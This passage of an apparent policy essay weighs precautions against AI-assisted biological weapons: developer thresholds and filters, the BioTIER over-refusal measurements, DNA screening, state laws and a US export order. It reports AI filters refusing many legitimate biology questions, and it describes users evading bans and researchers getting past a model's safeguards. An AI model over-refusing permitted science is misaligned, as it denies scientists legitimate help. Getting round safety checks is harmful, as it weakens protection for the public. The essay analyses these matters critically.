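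Both decisions resemble the European Commission's version of precaution more than the stricter Wingspread Statement. The companies had some evidence of danger, and they restricted the models instead of withholding them. Anthropic's decision was also provisional, since it could remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI's evidence was mixed. On a set of virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, though even GPT-4o, released the year before, had beaten the average human score. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. It correctly answered four of ten difficult questions that required searching the literature, while the older o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts who tried the system thought it could save trained researchers days of work,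 but they also found errors that could set a partly trained person back by months.

The company's main argument was that, although each model was only slightly better than the last, the improvements together could take a model over the threshold. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by 15%, the chance would double after five models (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01), but a trial with 153 people would probably miss every one of those increases. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor might therefore never add safeguards.

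OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary classification it had given ChatGPT agent. *Risky Business*, a paper from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the ChatGPT agent decision as a model for other developers because OpenAI had acted without definitive evidence of risk.

When a company acts as a precaution, it doesn't have to say what result would have convinced it that its model was dangerous, so outsiders can't tell whether it has applied the same standard to its next model. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a 2025 essay, accused Anthropic of changing an earlier commitment. A reader discussing the essay online wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its word by treating Opus 4 as if it had reached Level 3 without finding that it had.

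### From novices to expert teams

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that even a well-funded team would need to develop novel ones. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, so the harder decisions are now about CB-2.

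Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross the CB-2 threshold. These findings are compatible, because a state laboratory might work much faster with the model and still need a few exceptional scientists to design a new weapon. But it is hard to say where significant help ends and replacing an expert begins, and Anthropic makes that decision itself even though its own product is at stake.

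Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. The published evidence seems to support it, but much of that evidence comes from the subjective judgement of a few experts. Anthropic had let outside organisations examine an early version of the model for some other dangers, but it disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic releases each of these models in two forms instead of withholding them. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes Fable as the version for general use, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions and isn't available to the general public. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, when Fable's classifiers flag a biology question, the system either refuses or passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells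 the user. Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, has safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.1.

These filters are much broader than the ones of 2025. Anthropic designed the earlier filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, when its tests showed its models could not meaningfully help experts with dangerous research. It says it can no longer give that assurance, so it now restricts many questions a legitimate virologist might ask.

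### The scientists Anthropic blocked

Developers can also learn about danger by monitoring how people use their models. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which includes five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before.

| Work | What the filters did | What Claude contributed |
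|---|---|---|
| A grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible | Blocked the requests | Nothing at first, then some editing of later research documents |
| Plans for experiments on bird flu in mammals | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help, by Anthropic's estimate |
| A grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Let it through, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus | A complete draft in about an hour |
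| Two projects on venoms and toxins | Let most of it through, because the filters target known weapons | Help with the design of new molecules |

Anthropic established that the users had evaded its ban on customers in certain countries, and that some had hidden the purpose of their work. It also found signs that the chikungunya research would take place at a military institute. It could not establish that anyone meant to make a weapon, and its head of threat intelligence says the company doesn't know in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz, New York Times). Anthropic banned the users in the toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, which it could prove.

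Nobody appears to have confirmed the cases independently. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, partly because identifying people who may be innocent could endanger them. Two former US officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, read the report before it was published. Volz quotes Weber describing the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed. Weber's experience makes his opinion worth considering, but he and Monarez could not verify the cases just by reading Anthropic's account.

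Anthropic took the cases as a sign that researchers linked to worrying states want to use its models and will hide their identities to do so, not as evidence of an imminent threat. When it examined 30 days of activity associated with such states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The record makes misuse by organised groups more plausible. It is less relevant to the lone novice, the main concern in 2025, because the people in these cases were working scientists, often with institutional support. They already had much of the practical skill whose absence kept most participants in the large laboratory trial from finishing.

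The cases also show the limits of one developer acting alone. The operator of the service behind the chikungunya request regained access within days of the ban, and later sent other companies' models biology questions that Claude would refuse.

### What refusals cost

Every filter blocks some people who mean no harm. Anthropic admitted in 2025 that its classifiers might occasionally block legitimate questions, and the problem grew with the broader filters of 2026. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI commentator thezvi complained that Fable 5 handed users over to a weaker model for a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biological questions. The classifiers also flag requests about copying Claude or building rival AI systems, so they protect Anthropic's business as well as the public.

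SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark tests whether models answer dangerous biology questions and whether they refuse harmless ones. Experts with doctorate-level knowledge wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers. The first covers the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. The second covers risky research that should be open to verified scientists. The third covers harmless biology that everyone should be able to ask about, including questions close to the boundary. A model scores well if it refuses prompts in the first two tiers for ordinary users and answers those in the third.

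SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests from 6 October. Most models changed little, but two became less restrictive.

| Model and date | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | About 97% |
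| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | Up to 99% |

Opus 5.5 therefore left more than six in ten of the harmless questions unanswered in October. A week later it answered many more of them and still refused nearly as many dangerous ones. The old filter was less efficient, in Steel's sense, than it could have been, since one that blocked fewer harmless questions gave almost the same protection. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is far more useful to honest biologists, but it is also more useful to anyone who intends harm.

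Suppose, for illustration, that scientists put 10 million questions like BioTIER's harmless ones to Opus 5.5 each year, and that each unanswered question wastes $20 of their time. The October filter would cost them about $125 million a year and the November filter about $87 million. Preventing an outbreak with 100,000 deaths is worth $1.41 trillion at the official value of life. To break even, the October filter would have to lower the yearly chance of such an outbreak by about one in 11,000, and the November filter by about one in 16,000.

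The refusals may do more harm by delaying treatments than by wasting time. If a delay led to ten deaths, the loss would be another $141 million, more than the value of all the wasted time in either version. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

BioTIER depends on SecureBio's opinion of what a model should refuse, and a virologist might put some prompts in a different tier. A high refusal score also doesn't mean that a determined attacker would fail. But repeated tests are useful because a system card describes the safeguards only at or before release. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of hazardous prompts in one round of testing and 74% in a later round. Most of the later refusals came from a separate filter, so Google had probably strengthened its safeguards after release. An outsider who relied on the first figure would have underestimated them.

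### Checking people as well as questions

Filters have an inherent weakness in biology, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. One researcher designed molecules from venoms in search of painkillers, but the same tools could produce a paralysing agent. Anthropic concluded from such cases that a classifier can't allow the beneficial use while blocking the harmful one. It considers programmes for trusted users the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

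Under a vetted-access programme, the developer checks a person's identity and workplace, then gives them fuller access and records what they do. Everyone else gets the filtered model. Steel's consistency test supports a similar arrangement, in which vaccine researchers keep their tools but the public does not get unrestricted help. In the release example, vetted access could restore most of the benefit that guarded release loses when filters hinder scientists, without publishing the weights.

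Vetting users is less effective against a state. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, so the application might have passed an ordinary employment check. Anthropic mentions the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A developer can verify that such a person is a real scientist, but it can't easily find out what the employer will do with the results.

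Anthropic partly avoids this difficulty by excluding whole countries. Weber would go further and deny these models to all researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. That rule is easier to apply than judging each laboratory, but it shuts out people doing ordinary civilian science, which made up most of what Anthropic found. They may be working on treatments for diseases that cross borders.

Verification also requires record-keeping, which reduces users' privacy. Fable 5's users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, a condition that a company with confidential drug research might refuse. The records would help investigators and victims if a user caused harm, but an outbreak might begin long after the 30 days had passed.

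### How long a voluntary precaution lasts

A company can withdraw a precaution it has imposed on itself. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

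A reasonable objection to one company pausing alone is that a less careful rival may continue. The dangerous capability would then still arrive, and the careful company would have less money and influence to make it safe.

An obvious objection is that the new condition removes the pledge when it would matter most, since competitors are most likely to be close behind when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. Several companies could also each cite the others as a reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer to stop together. The biological filters Anthropic later introduced in June were broader than any it had used before, so its conduct doesn't suggest that it stopped caring about the danger. But filters are a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than a pause, so introducing them is weak evidence of what it would do if they proved inadequate.

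Rivals can also unintentionally undo a precaution such as Anthropic's filter on Claude. If an attacker could put a hazardous BioTIER question to both Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the chance that both would refuse is between 79% and 80%, however much their refusals overlap. The attacker would therefore get answers to about a fifth of the hazardous questions, mostly from Grok, while Opus alone would answer only about one in a hundred.

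Open-weight models further limit the protection that a developer's safeguards can provide. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. Suppose that unrestricted access to a new model would raise the yearly chance of a 100,000-death outbreak by 0.3 percentage points. Safeguards that worked perfectly would be worth about $4.2 billion if no open model matched the new one for a full year, but only about $1.4 billion if one did after four months.

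That is still a large benefit, and the developer gets another four months with each new model. But the safeguards only delay an attacker's access to any particular capability. The delay helps if governments use it for vaccines and disease surveillance, as Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer, and helps much less if they don't. The lag in biology could be longer or shorter than the general estimate.

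Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, may weaken the protection gained by withholding a model's weights. Anthropic reports that seven laboratories in China have tried to copy Claude in this way since its first disclosure in February 2026. According to Anthropic's research, a copied model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied answers contain little biology, and Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its products, so other researchers should test the claim. If it is right, even a developer that never publishes its weights can't keep a capability to itself for long.

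Some critics object to leaving the decision to companies. After the September report, the US congressman Greg Casar complained that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", as Common Dreams reported. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues for reviewing the most powerful American models for severe national security risks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes growing calls for the government to conduct such reviews in place of the current voluntary consultations. Compulsory review would prevent American developers from gaining an advantage by skipping the tests, but it would not bind foreign developers that publish their weights.

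## What laws and government actions single out

Laws have begun to require some precautions that AI developers had been taking voluntarily. The European Union, California and New York have laws for the largest AI models, and all of them cover biological weapons. These laws mostly require developers to test, plan and report, and none provides money for victims. American and British officials have also tightened the rules for ordering synthetic DNA and paid for better defences against outbreaks.

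### Rules for the largest models

The table compares these laws with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| | Harm covered | Duties before harm | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | "Systemic risk" to public health, safety, rights or society, with no set death toll | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
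| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks causing mass casualties or $500 million of damage; similar harms | Take reasonable care, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an auditor | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Publish a safety framework and test results, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
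| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Close to California's definition, after amendments | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

The two state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model, but it is a poor guide to biological danger. A biological design tool trained with a thousandth of that computing power could be more useful to a skilled attacker than a large chatbot. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, saying that smaller specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, but the law he signed a year later still uses a computing threshold.

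The EU Act mentions biological weapons only in its preamble, among the systemic risks that developers should consider. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

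The code invokes the precautionary principle, though the Act itself doesn't. The code's signatories recognise that the principle is important where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. They also agree to consider where the technology is heading as well as what current models can do. OpenAI reasoned the same way about ChatGPT agent.

The European Commission can fine a developer. It can also order the developer to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model or withdraw it if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about that risk. This standard requires evidence of danger but not proof, much like the one in the Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not affect copies already downloaded.

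### California's move from liability to transparency

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that failed to. After the governor vetoed the bill, its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, wrote SB 53, which does not include that duty. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) quotes him as calling the earlier bill "liability-focused" and the later one "more focused on transparency".

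SB 53's fines, capped at $1 million, are for breaking the law's own rules, for example by concealing an incident or ignoring a published safety framework. Schwarcz and Wolff describe the cap as a limit on penalties for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but a developer could owe a fine without having caused any harm. The fines don't compensate anyone. Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law, though SB 53 doesn't make their case easier to prove.

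A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's heavier duties begin. It would hardly affect the earlier firm's decision about whether to spend $600 million a year on a precaution. The European maximum would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover, so it could change that decision if the company thought a fine was likely. California's law also lets a developer weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can punish a company for breaking the commitments it makes, but not because those commitments are modest.

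The 50-person threshold is low for a definition of catastrophe. At the health department's value of $14.1 million per life, 50 deaths are a loss of about $705 million, which a leading developer could pay, so liability could still deter harms near the threshold. It would fail as a deterrent for an outbreak with 100,000 deaths, where the loss would be 2,000 times as large, yet the law requires the same framework and reports for both.

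Schwarcz and Wolff think California was right to choose transparency. They argue that courts and insurers can't manage risks without data, and that companies have little reason to volunteer it. American companies generally did not have to report cyberattacks, other than breaches of personal data, so for two decades nobody knew how often the attacks happened or which defences worked. Congress passed a broader reporting law only in 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff believe regulators could have begun collecting this information twenty years earlier if they had not relied on the private sector to do it.

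This is a good argument for reporting the many AI incidents that are too small or too embarrassing to become public. For biological attacks, reports could reveal stolen weights and blocked attempts, which would help officials judge whether the threat is plausible, but reports can't provide a record of outbreaks for calculating the odds. They also don't reduce the risk until someone acts on them, and SB 53 gives no official the power to block a dangerous model.

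### Immunity in return for reports

An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would protect developers from claims over "critical harms" if they published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. *Wired* reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and that Anthropic opposed it.

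The Illinois bill would create a strange incentive, because a merely careless developer might owe damages if its model helped someone injure 99 people but nothing if the attacker injured 100. The usual argument for limiting liability is that one enormous judgment could bankrupt a useful company. The nuclear industry's liability limit also addresses that risk, but reactor owners and their insurers must first pay victims up to about $16.3 billion. The Illinois bill would require only reports from the developers it protects.

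In June, Anthropic (2026) published the *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal mainly for the US federal government. Under the proposal, complying with a federal law would not give a developer immunity from liability, or even a presumption against it. Developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. Independent evaluators would review the results. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and policymakers could also give an agency power to seek a ban on new releases.

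The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic is large enough to bear these duties, and it would benefit if its rivals had to match precautions it already takes. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Anthropic's position on immunity is against its financial interest. Like the state laws, the proposal would leave out the makers of most biological design tools. Anthropic acknowledges that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities instead of computing power.

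### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order custom DNA from specialised suppliers. For two decades, many suppliers have voluntarily checked orders for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace this practice to concern over the chemical synthesis of a virus in 2002 and describe later American policy as a series of reactions.

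Under an April 2024 federal framework, scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The *OSTP AI Letter* (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026) asked the White House for an explanation after more than 400 days. In October, with a stricter screening standard about to take effect, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that suppliers still didn't have the promised guidance on how to apply it.

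The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised.

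The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening systems, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The False Claims Act also applies, as it does to the research policy of July 2026. The duties take effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

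The screening duty is a precautionary rule because it applies without anyone having to show that a particular order is dangerous. Its trigger is easier to apply than one based on an estimate of AI uplift, since a supplier only needs to know what a customer has ordered. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, which seems slow given that four new leading AI models came out during a single laboratory trial.

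The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which is its main weakness. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises reactions that the journal *Science* collected from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but hopes suppliers will apply it to all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

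Suppliers may not extend the checks voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A supplier that skips it may therefore win the business, so companies like his are asking for regulation that would make their competitors bear the same cost.

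Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening beyond federal grantees. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes the Senate version, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The Commerce Department would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and NIST would run a testing ground for new biosecurity tools. Many suppliers support such a law. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

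The AI executives have an obvious reason to prefer a rule that applies to someone else, but their position is consistent with that of DNA companies, which would have to do the screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to this industry support, bipartisan concern about national security, and several biosecurity incidents. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. She expects that many foreign suppliers would adopt screening to keep their American customers if the United States required it from everyone who sells there.

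### Why controls on materials can be cheaper

Hindustan Times reports that the open letter calls screening one of the "least disruptive" biosecurity measures. An invented example shows why that may be right. Suppose suppliers fill a million orders a year, an automatic check costs $5 per order, and one order in 200 needs a further review costing $300. Screening would then cost $6.5 million a year. At the official value of life, it would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of an outbreak with 100,000 deaths by about one in 217,000. In the earlier example, the less restrictive version of Claude Opus 5.5's biology filter had to lower that chance by one in 16,000, a much larger reduction.

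The difference arises because most scientists who order DNA never notice the check, whereas a chatbot filter blocks many ordinary questions. A supplier can also see a customer's real address and institution and ask why they want a flagged sequence, while a chatbot usually has only the user's own account of the purpose. The cost could still be much higher than in the example if the rules produced many false alarms. Esvelt expects the new policy to add a lot of work for safety officers at research institutions.

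Material controls also work whichever AI model an attacker uses. Suppose an attacker has five equally useful models to choose from, and one developer installs a perfect filter. He can switch to another model, so his chance of success hardly changes. If screening halves his chance of obtaining materials, it halves his overall chance of success whichever model he uses, including any he can download. Screening would also hinder an attacker who uses no AI.

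Most screening systems compare DNA orders with a database of known threats. Gammack warns that this becomes less reliable as AI helps scientists design sequences unlike anything in nature. Regulators would have to keep improving the tests, and the cost would rise. Screening would also do little to stop a state laboratory that can make its own DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening only one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines and preparing hospitals.

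### Layers of defence

Gronvall's view is close to the strategy RAND (2026) published in August. The strategy combines nine measures because, as its lead author Steph Guerra explains, determined people may get past any one of them. The measures are meant to address three ways AI could contribute: helping someone acquire a weapon, helping them avoid biosecurity controls, and making new kinds of biological agent possible. A chatbot filter is most relevant to the first, and many of the other measures would work without cooperation from AI companies.

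If each of nine independent barriers stopped only 20% of the attackers who reached it, about 13% of attackers (0.8⁹) would get past all nine. Real barriers aren't independent, because an expert with money and institutional support is likely to have an advantage at every stage. If 10% of attackers could get past any barrier of this kind, adding more would never reduce the share who succeed below 10%. Some of RAND's measures, such as public health preparedness, mainly reduce the harm from an attack, though they may also deter some attackers.

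RAND designed the strategy for events at least ten times as deadly as COVID-19, which has about seven million confirmed deaths. That is about 70 million deaths or more, while California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The larger scale justifies more expensive measures if the probability is the same, but Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. She proposes tiered access to the riskiest biological data, so that legitimate scientists could still use it. This might slow research that now depends on open datasets, and proportionality probably matters more here than in any other part of the strategy.

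A separate ranking of feasible measures, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), also combines controls on models with controls on materials. It recommends filters for biological design tools, better disease surveillance, and enforcement of existing rules on materials and equipment. Governments already have the legal authority to enforce those rules, so they could start without resolving the dispute over AI uplift.

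Britain has concentrated on detection and treatment. In October 2026 the government announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, with £100 million for a new laboratory and £65 million for disease surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens (WAM, *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). According to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the laboratory will be an independent non-profit organisation. It will begin by using AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine and treatment development.

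The laboratory creates no duties for developers and no penalties for anyone. Its work would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so the case for funding it doesn't depend on a forecast of AI misuse. If the whole £165 million (about $221 million) were counted as a single year's cost, the laboratory would have to lower that year's chance of a 100,000-death outbreak by about one in 6,400, or reduce the harm from outbreaks by an equivalent amount, to pay for itself.

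OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in support, mostly as credits for using their own models. Credits cost a company much less than their list price, so the two companies will spend less than that figure suggests. The laboratory may also come to depend on the companies whose products add to the danger. This is less worrying than it would be for a regulator, because the laboratory's task is to build defences. Britain tests advanced models through a different body, the AI Security Institute, which received another £120 million in the same announcement.

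### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government took a much more drastic precaution on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company or lived in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced AI model on national security grounds.

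The order concerned cyberattacks, not biology. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to look for flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said most of its other models could find the same flaw. It also said the government had given it no detailed written evidence, and officials appear to have published none. The government relaxed the order for trusted American organisations after about two weeks and lifted most of it after about 18 days.

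Secret evidence can be strong, and officials may have known of a threat that they couldn't describe without making it worse. A short suspension is a reasonable response to a danger that might be both serious and immediate, and a precautionary rule should allow for it. But outsiders had no way to compare the danger with the harm done by the suspension, and the order stated no public criterion that another developer could use to predict whether its own model would be suspended.

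The scope was also poorly matched to the problem. A restriction on foreigners became a complete shutdown, which also cut off American companies that were using the models to find and repair security flaws. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic resolved the dispute by strengthening its filters, giving the government earlier access to future models and agreeing to share information about misuse. The new filters block more harmless requests, but they are far less disruptive than a shutdown. If officials could have obtained the filters by threatening an order, the shutdown fails Steel's efficiency test. But Anthropic might have taken longer to agree while its models were still on sale.

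Officials reviewed and reversed the precaution within weeks, whereas the American funding pause on dangerous virus research lasted three years. However, that speed seems to have depended on commercial pressure and direct negotiation, so a small developer, or a university with a free biological tool, might have waited much longer.

Anthropic's June framework contains several ways to make such orders fairer. An agency would have to ask a court for the remedy, and any emergency measure would lapse after a set period unless the court upheld it. Officials would also have to treat equally capable models alike. A judge could examine classified evidence in private, so the government wouldn't have to publish details that might help an attacker. This procedure would have allowed the June order, at least for a few weeks.

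The order also shows what prompts officials to act. They issued no comparable order after Anthropic's assessment, that same month, of how much Mythos 5 without its safeguards could help well-resourced attackers with biological weapons. They had good reason to treat the two cases differently, since the biological safeguards were still working as far as anyone knew. But a demonstration on a real computer is also easier to understand than a panel's judgement about laboratory plans, and nobody can safely stage an equivalent demonstration in biology.

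### Does catastrophe crowd out everyday harm?

Some critics argue that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from existing harms, such as biased hiring software and false accusations. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI was causing damage in the present. If the critics are right, the earlier calculations leave out a downside of precaution against biological weapons.

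The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about catastrophic AI risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

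Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are large and were registered in advance, so they are good evidence that a few headlines don't displace other worries, but weaker evidence about years of news coverage. They also measure only public opinion. A person can worry about a second danger without worrying less about the first, but an agency that assigns four of its ten inspectors to biological weapons has only six for everything else.

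NIST could become a real example, because the DNA policy gives it standards to write, screening systems to test and suppliers to check, all "subject to the availability of funding". If Congress provides no new money, NIST will have to neglect either this work or something else. The British announcement is a rough measure of spending priorities. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that it also included 23 million for an institute that will study AI's effects on the economy, about a seventh of the sum for biosecurity. But a list of new AI spending leaves out the budgets of the long-established British bodies that already handle consumer protection, data privacy and discrimination.

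California's record is better evidence that a legislature can handle both kinds of harm. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and two weeks later signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. The EU Act has rules on hiring, credit and policing as well as systemic risk. These examples make it hard to believe that attention to one kind of harm excludes the other. Attention to catastrophes may still have crowded out some laws on other harms, since nobody knows what else lawmakers would have passed with more time.

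Lawsuits over everyday harms could also have the opposite effect. They have a named victim, a transcript and often a grieving family, and they return to the news as the case proceeds. Sunstein's point that people focus on dangers that come easily to mind applies here as well. Because an outbreak that hasn't happened produces no lawsuits, a legislator who hears every month about cases involving teenagers and chatbots may reasonably conclude that everyday harms are the main danger of AI.

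Differences in how the two California laws are enforced could reinforce this. Under SB 243, an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend on what officials consider urgent. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties. If the office is busy, or a new attorney general has other priorities, a developer could neglect its safety framework for years without penalty.

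The delay to the DNA policy fits the same pattern, although disagreement within the government or a shortage of staff might explain it equally well. Officials missed their deadline by 15 months on a measure that scientists, suppliers and AI companies supported, and nobody could sue them for damages over the delay. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raine family sued. A legislature could reduce this imbalance by writing deadlines into the law and letting outside groups ask a court to enforce them, as some American environmental statutes do.

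## What insurers cover, exclude and look at

An insurer that covers an AI company loses money if the company is careless, so it has a reason to inspect the company's models before anyone is hurt. Unlike a regulator, it can also refuse to insure the company. Since 2025 many insurers have prepared to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and the few that sell specialised AI cover offer small amounts. These changes matter less for an outbreak, because many policies already excluded epidemics.

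### Nine tests of insurability

Insurers often judge a new kind of risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five concern whether an insurer can calculate a price. Losses should occur at random, the largest possible loss should be bearable, the average loss should be moderate, losses should happen often enough to study, and the customer shouldn't know far more about the risk than the insurer does. Two concern the market. Customers must be able to afford the premium, and the coverage limit must be high enough to be useful to them. The last two require the insurance to be legal and consistent with public policy.

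The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI. The worst problems it found were the maximum possible loss, the average loss and customers knowing more about the risk than insurers. CSIS reports this result in two different ways. The body of its paper lists the same three failures, five criteria under strain and one that AI meets. Its key judgments list loss frequency as a failure instead of average loss, and describe all six remaining criteria as at risk. The Geneva Association's original supports the version in the body. In the full assessment, the Geneva Association (2026) expects that AI losses will become frequent enough in the medium term to study.

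That expectation is reasonable for the business losses the assessment covers. But the assessment leaves out harms to society, and the Geneva Association admits that the ratings are open to interpretation. An outbreak would rate much worse on at least three criteria.

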